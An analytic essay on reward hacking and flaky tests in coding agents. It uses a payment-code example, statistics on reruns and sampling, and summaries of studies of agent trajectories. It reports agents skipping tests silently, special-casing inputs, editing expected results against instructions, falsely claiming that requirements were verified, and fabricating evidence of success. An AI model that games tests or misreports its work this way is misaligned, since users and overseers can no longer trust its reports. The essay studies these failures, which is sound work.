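One possible criterion is intent: an agent hacks if it knowingly gets a test to pass without doing the task. The best argument for this criterion is that it separates cheating from incompetence, which need different remedies. Better tests would catch more honest mistakes, but an agent that knowingly games one check may look for a way around the next. However, intent is hard to establish. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which is visible in the model's written reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the model writes a plausible but false account that hides the exploit. A reviewer who relied on stated reasons would favour models that write little or write misleadingly. The commands an agent runs are better evidence, but they can't settle every case, since an agent might raise a timeout to get a pass or because it sincerely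 considers the limit too strict.

Another criterion is the effect on the true goal. This is closest to what the user cares about, can be partly measured with held-out tests, and doesn't require guessing the agent's intent. But it counts honest mistakes as hacking and misses hacking attempts that fail. It also depends on whose goal is meant. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, many violations consisted of copying the official fix from the repository's history. This defeats a benchmark meant to measure problem-solving, but a shop owner who wanted working discount codes would probably be satisfied with the copied fix.

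The remaining criterion is disclosure, or whether the agent told the user how it got the pass. An open report lets the user reject a doubtful edit, and a reviewer can check the report against the trajectory. Disclosure works poorly if nobody reads the report, as in training that rewards every pass automatically. A report can also disclose an edit and still be misleading. In one case from Luo and colleagues, the task required a version field to default to "1.0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed that default because it made existing tests fail. It admitted this in its summary but still claimed to have verified every requirement, and the judges labelled this a violation.

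In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found that an existing test contradicted the requested behaviour, followed the request, and disclosed that the test still failed. One judge called the pass unearned and another called it legitimate. "Legitimate" seems the better label because the disclosure let the user see the conflict and decide which behaviour to keep.

### The criteria on the payment task

In the payment task, the agent has fixed the discount, but the timeout test fails on a busy machine. The table shows whether one version of each of five possible responses would count as reward hacking under each criterion.

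| What the agent does | Intent | Effect | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the suite to see whether the failure repeats, and reports only the pass; the code is sound | No | No | Yes |
| Raises the timeout just to get a pass, and says so; the old limit was arbitrary | Yes | No | No |
| Adds retries because it believes the test is flaky, and says so; the code really does lock up | No | Yes | No |
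| Skips the flaky test just to get a pass, and doesn't mention it; the code is sound | Yes | No | Yes |
| Returns 80 for the tested price and code, and says so; other codes still fail | Yes | Yes | No |

Rerunning a failed test is a reasonable way to investigate the failure. But if the agent reruns the test until it passes, then reports only the passing run as "all tests pass", that is a mild form of reward hacking, even if the code turns out to be sound. The score has improved, but the program and the evidence that it works have not. The agent could avoid this by reporting that "the timeout test failed twice and passed once on the same code".

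Raising a payment test's timeout from two seconds to sixty removes a real requirement if the bank abandons payments after two seconds, but it may be a proper repair if somebody picked two seconds arbitrarily. The agent should therefore find out where the limit came from, or ask, before changing it. Explicit instructions also matter. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that changed a test's expected results after the user had said that the tests needed no changes. The judge labelled that pass unearned but not a violation.

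**Adding an automatic retry** to a test makes rerunning until green permanent and applies it to failures nobody has seen yet. If the payment code locks up in one run out of ten, and runs are independent, a test with three tries fails only once in a thousand. Some projects accept that risk, but the choice belongs to the maintainers. A retry in the payment code itself is riskier because it could charge a customer twice.

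Developers also skip flaky tests, and an agent that does so isn't reward hacking if it has evidence that the test is flaky and reports the skip. Skipping the test without telling the user is reward hacking, because the user will assume that the suite still checks the two-second limit.

**Special-casing an input.** A line that returns 80 for a price of 100 and a 20 per cent discount code is the clearest case here. If the agent disclosed it, the line would be an honest placeholder, but the discount would still be broken. Reviewers can find other special cases hard to judge. In an image-rendering task, GPT-5.5 compared its output with the reference image and added a correction for part of one row of pixels, which raised the similarity from 0.988 to 0.994, past the required 0.99. The judges in the study by Luo and colleagues gave this correction only a low-confidence label, short of a violation.

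No single criterion handles all five cases sensibly. Disclosure and effect are the most useful criteria for a programmer who reads the agent's report, because the changes, the trajectory and held-out tests provide evidence on both. Intent matters more to developers who want to predict what the model will do elsewhere.

### Failures that agents dismiss

An agent can also leave the timeout test failing and call it flaky without evidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, studied a closely related habit. They gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each of which extends one software feature over 2 to 10 stages, and graded every stage with hidden tests. They recorded whether the agent stopped after a successful check, without verification, after dismissing a failure, after ignoring one, or without doing any work. If the agent dismissed a failure as unrelated or pre-existing, they labelled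 the claim as supported by a baseline test, unverified, or contradicted by the trajectory. A baseline test runs the same test on the code from before the stage began.

Of 2,630 stages, 367 ended with the agent's own last test failing. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated or pre-existing, but it had run the baseline test in only 23 of the 321 (7.2%). The labels look fairly reliable, since a human reviewer agreed with the models' judgment of the evidence in 41 of 44 cases.

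Although the agents rarely checked their explanations, many of their dismissals may still have been correct. The hidden tests of the new behaviour passed in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test, not far below the 52.7% for stages that ended with a passing one. But those hidden tests could pass even if the agent had broken an older feature, so they don't confirm the agents' explanations.

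Dismissing a failing test as flaky without evidence is not in itself reward hacking, because the test still fails and the agent has admitted it. The agent's mistake is presenting a guess as a finding. The guess becomes part of a hack if the agent uses it to justify skipping the test, or if a reviewer accepts the work as a pass because of it.

A baseline test works well for identifying failures that occur on every run, such as one caused by a missing library, but it is less conclusive for the timeout test. A failure on the original code would show that the test can fail without the agent's edit, but a single pass would show very little because a flaky test passes most of the time.

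## What rerunning a flaky test can and cannot show

Each run of a flaky test is a noisy measurement of the code, so an agent that sees the timeout test fail has good reason to run it again. How much the agent learns depends on how it uses the results.

### Accepting the first pass

Suppose the agent's payment code is either correct or has a defect that sometimes makes it lock up under load, and both are equally likely before any test has run. Correct code passes the timeout test in 80% of runs and defective code in 30% (invented numbers), and the runs are independent. If the agent reruns until green, with a limit of $k$ runs, the chances that it accepts the code are

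$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) = 1 - 0.2^k, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{defective}) = 1 - 0.7^k.$$

| Runs allowed | Correct code accepted | Defective code accepted | Share of accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

Correct code usually passes within two runs, so later runs mostly give defective code more chances to pass. With enough reruns, the agent accepts everything, and a pass doesn't show whether the code is correct.

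If the agent instead runs the test five times and accepts the code only if at least three runs pass, it accepts 94% of correct code and 16% of defective code. Now 85% of the accepted code is correct. This rule does better with the same unreliable test because it counts failures. Rerunning until green ignores them, so it treats code that fails four times and then passes the same as code that passes immediately.

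The chance that the code is correct depends on how many failures came before the pass. It is 73% after a pass on the first run, 43% after one failure and then a pass, and 18% after two failures and then a pass. The last two are lower than the 50% the agent started with. A programmer needs the whole sequence of results to work this out, and the report "the timeout test passes" leaves out the failures. Choosing the one favourable run is a small case of regressional Goodhart. Some tools keep part of the record. Aspect's *Managing flakiness* explains that Bazel, a build tool that teams commonly set to two or three attempts, marks a test with mixed results as "FLAKY".

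Developers often trust a pass that follows a failure. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) reports that the company's engineers tended to believe passes but retry failures, and says it has no good theoretical explanation for this. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes the same habit as standard practice, in which developers can ignore a failure if the test then passes on the same version.

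The habit makes sense if defective code can never pass. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) makes that assumption for a Google system that searches for the change that broke a test. In the example above, if defective code never passed, instead of passing 30% of the time, all accepted code would be correct however often the agent reran the test. But if defective code passed 5% of the time, the share of accepted code that is correct would fall from 94% with one run to 71% with ten. The assumption suits the original discount bug but not a defect that appears only under load.

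### Optional stopping and Wald's test

In statistics, optional stopping means collecting data until the result looks favourable. It misleads if the analysis then treats the amount of data as fixed in advance. A pass is moderately good evidence that the code works if the agent allowed itself only one run, since defective code passes just 30% of the time. It is almost no evidence if the agent would have rerun the test up to ten times to get a pass.

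Stopping early is fine if the rule uses all the results. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which can stop after any run but has a limit for rejection as well as for acceptance. The tester tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be if the code were correct than if it were defective. In the payment example, each pass multiplies this ratio by $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$ and each failure by $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$.

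For target error rates of about 10%, Wald's limits are 9 and 1/9. Three passes in a row bring the ratio to 19, so the agent accepts the code. Two failures in a row bring it to 0.08, so the agent rejects it. A failure and then a pass leave it at 0.76, and the agent would need three more passes in a row to accept. Across all possible sequences, this procedure rejects about 7% of correct code, accepts about 6% of defective code, and takes between four and five runs on average. Requiring at least three passes in five runs would accept 16% of defective code.

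All these figures depend on the runs being independent. If another job keeps the machine busy for ten minutes, five reruns within one minute are closer to a single measurement than to five. The agent would learn more by rerunning the test later or on another machine.

Facebook's model separates lasting conditions from random failures. It gives each test a probability $p_b$ of being in a "bad state", in which it is bound to fail, and a probability $p_f$ of failing in a good state. Facebook tries to keep outside conditions the same between attempts, so the model assumes that the state doesn't change on a retry. The probability of a failure followed by a pass is then $(1-p_b)\,p_f\,(1-p_f)$, and the probability of two failures is $p_b + (1-p_b)\,p_f^2$. For example, if $p_b$ is 5% and $p_f$ is 10%, about 6% of cases end in two failures, and 84% of those are due to a bad state. However, the cause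 of a bad state can be either broken code or a problem outside the code, such as a failure in a service the test relies on.

### Running the test on the unchanged code

Some failures have nothing to do with the agent's change. Suppose the timeout test depends only on machine load, and the agent is unsure whether it has fixed the discount arithmetic. Correct and defective versions then pass with the same probability $q$, so the agent accepts each with probability $1-(1-q)^k$, and the chance that the accepted code is correct stays at 50% for every $k$. Requiring three passes in five doesn't help, because the number of passes has the same distribution for both versions.

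It is more useful to run the test on the code as it was before the edit. Imagine that the timeout test has failed three times on the edited code, and that the agent considers three explanations equally likely at the start:

- The edit broke the code, so the test always fails on the new version and always passes on the old one.
- The test is flaky and passes half the time on either version.
- Something outside the code, such as a missing library, makes the test fail every time on both.

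After the three failures, the chance of flakiness is 6%, and the edit and the outside cause are each 47% likely. More runs of the edited code would rule out flakiness but could never show which of the other two is to blame, since the test would fail every time in either case. Running the old code once can distinguish them. If it passes, the chance that the edit is to blame rises to 94%; if it fails, the chance of an outside cause rises to 94%. Wang and colleagues found that when agents dismissed a failure, they usually had not made this comparison.

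The comparison can still go wrong if conditions change between the runs. The old version may pass on a quiet machine and the new one fail an hour later when the machine is busy. Henderson and colleagues guard against this when they check whether their system has blamed the right change. They look for a pass on the old version both before and after a failure on the new one, and they distrust a result they can't reproduce 17 hours later. An agent could alternate between the two versions for the same reason.

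A failure on the old code also doesn't prove that the edit is harmless. The edit might slow the payment code enough to raise the failure rate from 10% to 30%. The agent would need about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. It would probably need far fewer runs if it measured how long each version takes to handle the bank's reply, because a pass or fail shows only whether that time exceeded two seconds.

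### A limit on reruns

How often should an agent rerun a failing test before it starts to look for a bug? Suppose that, before the first failure, the test was equally likely to be broken, so that it fails every time, or flaky, so that it passes half its runs. After $n$ failures and no passes, the chance that it is flaky is

$$\frac{(1/2)^n}{1+(1/2)^n} = \frac{1}{1+2^n}.$$

That gives 33% after one failure, 11% after three and 3% after five. A single pass would rule out a broken test here, because a broken test never passes.

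The next run passes with half that probability. If it does, the agent avoids a search for a bug that doesn't exist, which would have cost $W$. With a cost of $c$ per run, another run is worth its cost only if

$$\frac{W}{2(1+2^n)} > c.$$

Suppose the search takes 20 minutes and each run takes one. After three failures, another run saves an average of 1.1 minutes of searching, slightly more than the minute it takes. After four failures, another run would save only 0.6 minutes, so the agent should stop at four runs in total. If each run took six seconds, the limit would be seven runs, and if each took four minutes, the agent shouldn't rerun the test at all. Halving the time a run takes adds only about one run to the limit. Each failure reduces the value of the next run, so the agent has no reason to continue past the limit.

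The conclusion to draw from reruns also depends on how likely flakiness was beforehand. If the chance of flakiness after the first failure is 84%, roughly Google's figure for submitted changes, five more failures would still leave a 14% chance. If it is 13%, as on Travis CI, two more failures would reduce it to less than 4%. An agent in the middle of an edit should therefore usually stop rerunning a test sooner than a server that tests finished changes.

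How much a repeated failure shows depends partly on how often a flaky test fails. If it passes half the time, each further failure halves the odds that flakiness is the cause. If it passes 90% of the time, each further failure divides those odds by ten. Facebook puts the lowest achievable flakiness well below 1% for unit tests and at up to 10% for some frameworks that test a whole program. A second failure in a row from an ordinary unit test is therefore strong evidence of a lasting cause.

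Another way to set a limit is by how many runs a flaky test is likely to need before it passes. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses $1-(1-P_{\text{pass}})^n$ for the chance of at least one pass in $n$ further runs. For a 95% chance, a test that passes 80% of the time needs two runs, one that passes half the time needs five, and one that passes 30% of the time needs nine. Henderson and colleagues apply the same logic with a stricter threshold, where a test that falsely fails 20% of the time needs six runs before the chance that they all fail drops below one in 10,000. These formulas give the chance that a flaky test keeps failing, but the chance that a repeatedly failing test is flaky also depends on how likely it was to be flaky before the reruns.

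A low limit on reruns misses some flaky failures. Ge and Zhang found that 10,406 of their 35,634 flaky builds (29%) needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed up to 20. These figures leave out builds that developers gave up on before the outcome changed, so the true share is probably higher. An agent that reaches its limit hasn't shown that the test is sound. It should compare results on the old code if it hasn't already, and report how often the test failed.

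Henderson and colleagues tested a more flexible approach on about 13,600 test breakages at Google, of which about 40% were flaky failures. After each run, their algorithm updates the probability that each recent change caused the breakage, and the probability that none did. The starting probabilities come from the test's history and from how closely each changed file is connected to the test. This was more accurate than a binary search through the changes, even when the search repeated every failed run. Adding repeats improved the search's accuracy only up to a point, while the number of runs kept rising. The full version of the algorithm also needed fewer runs than every other method tested except the binary search without repeats.

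Most of the gain came from flaky failures. When a change was at fault, the algorithm found it 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the plain search. The cases also came from a production system that used the same algorithm, which may have favoured it.

It takes many more runs to find out whether a passing test is flaky. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) cites earlier work in which detecting half of a suite's flaky tests took at least 100 reruns on average. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that a test that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of being exposed in 100 runs and a 63% chance in 1,000. It recommends a few reruns for each change, more at night, and still more before a release. If an agent writes a new test and it passes five times, those passes rule out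 only severe flakiness.

### Sampling new code until it passes

An agent can also respond to a failure by writing different code and testing that. This changes the calculation, because every run now tests a new program. Let $\pi$ be the share of the model's attempts that are correct, $T$ the probability that the check accepts a correct attempt, and $F$ the probability that it accepts a defective one. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the chance that the first accepted attempt is correct as

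$$\frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

If the agent discards each failed program and samples new code, the first program to pass has a 73% probability of being correct with the numbers used earlier ($\pi = 0.5$, $T = 0.8$, $F = 0.3$), whether it is the first attempt or the fiftieth. When the agent reran one program up to ten times, that probability fell to 51%, because the same defective code had more opportunities to pass. Sampling more programs makes the agent more likely to find one that passes, without changing the probability that it is correct.

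This puts a limit on accuracy that more attempts cannot raise. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured that limit on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. They checked the programs with the benchmarks' original tests, then used much larger sets of tests to determine which of the passing programs were correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's function also converted those numbers to integers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

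Weaker models passed less often, and a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. For some, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts would let them catch up. The incorrect programs that passed also tended to be worse code in other ways, such as ignoring instructions about naming or comments.

In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a false pass, and counted a task with no passing program as 0. They ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

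Later attempts at a task are worse, even though the model doesn't remember the earlier ones, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the defective ones. A program that passes on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being correct. If the first attempt fails, the task is probably hard, so a program that passes on the second has only a 58% chance of being correct. On the third attempt the chance falls to 42%, so the best limit is two attempts if a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good.

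The low limits don't hold for the Code Llama and Command models, whose rate of false passes rose much more slowly. Their best limit was therefore much higher, especially when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The tasks were also short, and the models are now old. More importantly for coding agents, each attempt in the experiment was independent, whereas an agent can use the error message to correct its next attempt. That could raise the share of correct attempts or help the agent find a false pass. The experiment's tests also had no false failures, so it doesn't cover flaky tests.

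The ceiling applies to a fixed check, and a stricter check can raise it. Dorner and colleagues study checks that give a score, where the user sets the passing score. For a flaky test, the score can be the number of passes in repeated runs. If the agent accepts new payment code only when it passes the timeout test five times out of five, it accepts 33% of correct programs but only 0.24% of defective ones. About 99% of accepted programs are then correct, though the agent has to write about six on average instead of two. Rerunning wouldn't help with the discount test, which misses the same defect every time.

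Even a very strict threshold may leave a ceiling. If some defective programs score as highly as the best correct ones, Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches

$$\frac{\lambda\pi}{\lambda\pi + (1-\pi)},$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times more likely a correct attempt is than a defective one to reach the very top scores. For $\lambda = 10$, the limit is 91% if half of the attempts are correct but 53% if a tenth are. They show that choosing the best of $n$ attempts has the same limit, though under mild conditions it is less accurate than taking the first acceptable attempt for the same average number of attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the theory to show how the result also depends on the generator's coverage, which concerns how well its attempts cover the good answers.

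Improving the score itself can also raise the ceiling. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which uses language models to judge agents' trajectories, reports that repeated evaluation improves the judgments and therefore the choice among several attempts. Like counting passes in five runs, repeating the evaluation helps because it adds evidence about each attempt.

A developer who finds that three attempts work better than one can't assume that thirty will be better still, because results from a few attempts don't show how high accuracy can go. Dorner and colleagues prove that two checks can give the same accuracy up to any chosen number of attempts and then diverge, with one reaching perfect accuracy and the other falling to zero. If a higher score from the check always means a better chance of being correct, accuracy can't fall, but it may stay where it is or rise to 100%. The same researchers saw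 a milder divergence on school mathematics problems, where two language models used as checks gave equal accuracy over a few attempts, but a clear gap opened as the number grew.

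## How agents spend effort on failures they cannot fix

A limit on reruns helps only if the agent considers that the test might be wrong. If a payment test times out because the machine is busy, an agent that assumes the test is right will look for the fault in the payment code, even though the code is correct.

### How a false failure misdirects the loop

Suppose the agent concludes that its correct discount fix slowed the code down and caused the timeout failure. It removes a step that looks slow, such as a check that the bank's reply matches the order. The machine is less busy on the next run, so the test passes. The agent wrongly treats the removal as a performance fix, and the code has lost a safeguard that no test covers.

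An edit that does nothing can often appear to fix a flaky test. If the timeout test fails falsely in 20% of runs, it will pass after a useless edit 80% of the time, and the rarer the false failures, the more often such an edit seems to work. An agent might start out thinking it equally likely that the edit repaired broken code, which had made the test fail every time, or that the test is flaky and the edit did nothing. A pass is certain in the first case and 80% likely in the second, so it raises the chance of a real repair only from 50% to 56%. The agent would learn more by undoing the edit and rerunning the test. A failure would then raise the chance of a real repair to 86%, and a pass would show that the code had not needed the edit.

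The agent might instead give up on the discount fix. If it discards any change after one failed test run, and the timeout test is the only source of false failures, it throws away one correct fix in five. This does little harm when an agent samples independent programs, because the next attempt is as likely to be correct as the last. But an agent in a loop keeps its conversation, which now records the correct fix as a failure. It may avoid that fix for the rest of the run and spend its remaining effort on worse ideas.

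An occasional false failure won't usually delay an agent for long. If a test falsely fails in 20% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of three false failures in a row is under 1%. Large suites can delay it longer. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, 63% of suite runs fail with nothing wrong. An agent that makes an edit after every failed run would make 1.7 needless edits on average before the suite passes, and about one time in ten it would see at least five failed runs in a row. A different test would usually fail each time, which suggests that the edits aren't causing the failures. If the cause persists, as when a machine stays busy all afternoon or a library is no longer available, the loop can last until the budget runs out.

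This account is inferred from how the loop works, because there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers made an agent's tests fail intermittently and measured what it did next. Benchmarks also tend to screen out such failures. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 100 large features from real software projects and includes a task only if its tests gave the expected results with the reference solution. The agents also ran without network access, which rules out failures from a dropped connection. Trajectory studies based on benchmarks can therefore show how agents handle failures in general, but they probably contain fewer false failures than agents meet in everyday work.

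Persistence is useful when the agent can learn something new from another attempt. In the payment task, the agent could measure how long the shop takes to handle the bank's reply, first on an idle machine and then while another job is running. If the time rises from 0.3 seconds to 2.4, the load is a likely cause of the failure. Rewriting the same function for the fourth time gives much weaker evidence, because the test could pass either because the rewrite worked or because the other job finished. So the number of attempts alone doesn't show whether an agent is stuck.

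### Repeated test runs

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, measured how often agents repeat a test without changing the program. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. One agent was Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, and the other three used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source harness, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. They split each of the 1,200 trajectories at each edit to the program. If the agent ran the same test several times between two edits, they treated the last run as potentially useful and counted the earlier ones as repeats.

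Of the four agents, Claude Code repeated a test in the smallest share of tasks (50%) and Mini-SWE-Agent with MiniMax-M3 in the largest (83%). The MiniMax agent averaged 5.3 repeats per task, while the others averaged between 2.1 and 2.5. The repeats accounted for about 0.8% of the cost of a task for Claude Code and 5.4% for the MiniMax agent. These figures include only the price of the model's tokens, not the time and hardware needed to run the tests, so they could understate the cost of repeating a 20-minute suite.

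Between 48% and 73% of the repeats came one step after the previous run of the same test, and many of these may have been sensible. Hu and colleagues identify three common causes of repetition: the agent doesn't know how the project runs its tests, it loses or misreads the output, or it keeps reconsidering the same diagnosis without acting. They don't list flakiness, and the counting rule doesn't account for it. If an agent reruns the timeout test once to see whether it fails again, that rerun counts as a repeat.

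These reruns differ from case to case. On a Django task, Claude Code tried eight times to run a test with a command that could not find the right module. It then looked up the project's own test runner, and all 31 tests passed. On another task, the MiniMax agent ran one test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently to find the cause of two exceptions. When that failed, it set its own change aside and ran the test on the old code, which showed that the exceptions came from the environment, specifically an incompatibility with Python 3.9.

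In the most extreme case, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 had one failing test left, and that test was wrong because it expected behaviour that the task asked the agent to remove. The agent recognised this but could not decide whether its instructions allowed it to update the test. Although rerunning tests could not settle that question, it ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without making another edit, until it had used up its 250 steps and failed the task.

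This way of counting misses edits to correct code between runs, which would do the most damage after a false failure. Each edit creates a new version, so the next run doesn't count as a repeat. An agent could make ten needless changes to the payment code and have no repeated runs.

Written advice had mixed effects. Hu and colleagues gave the agents seven general principles, including one to rerun tests only when the code had changed or new evidence justified it. On 200 further SWE-bench Verified tasks, repeats fell by 39% for Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 but by only 5% for Claude Code. On 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Code's repeats rose by 46%, but only from about 0.5 to 0.7 per task. These counts varied by about 16% on average between identical experiments, so the smaller changes may be noise. Total cost fell by 8% to 42% in six of the eight combinations of agent and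 benchmark, but the advice also covered other habits, such as rereading files. For a flaky test, advice against rerunning tests on unchanged code could backfire, because an agent that doesn't rerun the test may edit the code instead.

### Repairing the wrong cause

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, provide the best evidence of what happens after an agent settles on a wrong explanation. They studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and three harnesses. A language model drafted a description of each run, and two people checked the evidence and decided the labels. For each failed run, the labels mark the decisive error and the "lock-in" step, after which the agent never recovered.

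The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the decisive error came at step 7. In one example, an agent tried to create a shared folder and got the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the sudo program was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. Acting on unchecked assumptions like this caused 31% of the failures. Blaming an edit for a test failure caused by a slow machine would be the same mistake.

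Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by what the agent mostly did after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
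| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected that something was wrong and kept working on it, so this behaviour wasted the most steps. The 39% is a share of the steps after lock-in, not of all the agents' work, and it covers every kind of wrong diagnosis. Obstacles outside the agent's control caused 9% of the failures, but the study has no separate category for flaky tests. It also excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure problems.

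Lock-in is the step after which a run never recovers, so it can be identified only in hindsight. An agent therefore can't reliably follow an instruction to stop there. When Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the opening part of each of 600 runs, it flagged at most 9% of the failures before lock-in.

Recovery time is easier to observe. Among the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, and the median recovery took 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. The researchers suggest that an agent should limit its repair effort once it goes well beyond the usual length of a successful recovery. The limit would need to be generous, since stopping at the median of 5 steps could cut off nearly half of the successful recoveries. Some of the gap between 5 and 12 steps probably comes from harder tasks, which take longer to repair whether or not the agent has the right diagnosis.

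Successful agents also made better use of error messages. These appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but 92% of the successful agents acted on at least one before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed agents. Responding to real errors is associated with success, but an agent that responds to every failing test would also respond to false failures, such as those caused by a busy machine.

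In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point claimed a result and supported it with fake evidence. The table gives 15% because it counts only runs where fabrication was the main activity. Fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of the cases, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a response to failure and not its cause. The order gives some support for this, but the reviewers may have placed lock-in at the step where fabrication began because an agent that starts inventing results has stopped trying to recover.

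These runs used models from 2025. Repair seems to be a smaller part of the problem in *Lolbench*, where Peng and colleagues tested newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on much larger tasks. They tested 28 combinations of model and harness, and used rules and a language model to divide the blame for each failure among different kinds of work. About 12% of the blame went to attempts at repair, and about a third to failure to find all the relevant code. After a failed check, the agents still spent 44% of their turns looking for relevant code. That makes sense if the cause is in a file they haven't read, but reading code wouldn't reveal that a check failed because the machine was busy.

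Signs that an agent is repeating its work are weak evidence of why a run failed. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,500 trajectories from five agents on SWE-bench Verified for cases where an agent repeatedly read and edited the same file, and the edits failed or were later overwritten. An agent might behave similarly if random test failures kept leading it to change its approach. The pattern appeared in 8.8% of failed runs and 5.0% of successful ones, but it was four times as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, so difficulty could explain the gap. On SWE-bench Pro, it was more common in successful runs.

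Long searches were a more consistent warning sign. Shu and colleagues defined a search loop as at least ten consecutive searches or file reads with no edits or tests in between. Search loops occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones, and they were also more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Pro. Even so, stopping agents at their first search loop would have interrupted two fifths of the successful runs.

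### Loops in production

Benchmarks can't show how often agents get stuck in ordinary work. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) reports "infinite loops" in 5.21% of about 42,800 trajectories from developers at Meta over five weeks. The paper defines an infinite loop as a cycle of repeated actions or reasoning with little or no progress, for example when an agent makes the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row. Despite the name, these loops can end.

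A language model classified the trajectories, and Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of its flags to be correct. Correctly flagged loops could therefore make up as little as 4.2% of all trajectories, though any loops the model missed would raise the total. The category also includes repeated attempts to fix syntax errors and merge conflicts, so the share of loops that began with a failing test, let alone a flaky one, is unknown.

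Separate figures for two newer models were lower, at 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus, the stronger model, looped more often, and the difference is too large to be chance. The model itself may not be the cause, since Nanda and colleagues don't report assigning tasks at random and developers may have given Opus the harder ones. A rate of 2% to 5% is low for any one request, but at a company with thousands of developers it means agents regularly get stuck. Some misbehaving agents recovered before the researchers' system could send them guidance, so a looping agent doesn't always need to be interrupted.

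### What a long run costs

Failed runs tend to be longer and more expensive than successful ones. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, summarises earlier studies in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer and failed attempts used up to four times the resources. The cost can grow faster than the number of steps because the harness sends the model the accumulated conversation at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text $t$, the model processes a total of

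$$t + 2t + \dots + nt = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,t$$

over $n$ steps. A 30-step run processes $465t$. If the agent then spends another 21 steps repairing the wrong problem, the median in the table above, the total rises to $1{,}326t$, nearly three times as much for 70% more steps. Discounts for text that the model has recently processed make this cheaper, and summarising the conversation slows the growth, but late mistakes still tend to cost more per step than early ones.

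Cost also varies when an agent repeats the same tasks. Hu and colleagues ran each agent three times, and Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $0.67, $0.61 and $0.64 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a standard deviation of 5.4% of the mean. The cost varied even though the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was set to zero.

These averages hide most of the variation in what a single task costs, because expensive and cheap runs cancel out. If the tasks vary independently, an average over 200 of them has a standard deviation $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ times smaller than that of a typical single task. The 5.4% would then imply a standard deviation of about 76% of the mean cost for one task. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and anything that affected all the tasks in a run, such as a change at the model's provider, would make 76% too high. But if it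 is approximately right, a run that costs twice the average is not unusual, and a high bill is poor evidence that an agent has been stuck on a failure it cannot fix.

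## How often agents exploit tests, and what repeated failure adds

An agent that keeps failing a test may stop looking for the fault and start looking for a way around the test. Researchers measure how often agents exploit tests in several ways, all of which miss something:

- Impossible tasks: researchers alter the tests so that no honest solution can pass, and count every pass as an exploit. This doesn't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists, and it misses exploits that fail.
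- Held-out tests: researchers compare the pass rate on tests the agent can see with the rate on tests it can't. An honest mistake can also cause a gap, and an exploit that passes the hidden tests leaves none.
- File-edit detection: a script flags any change to the test files. It misses exploits inside the program itself and flags proper repairs to a test.
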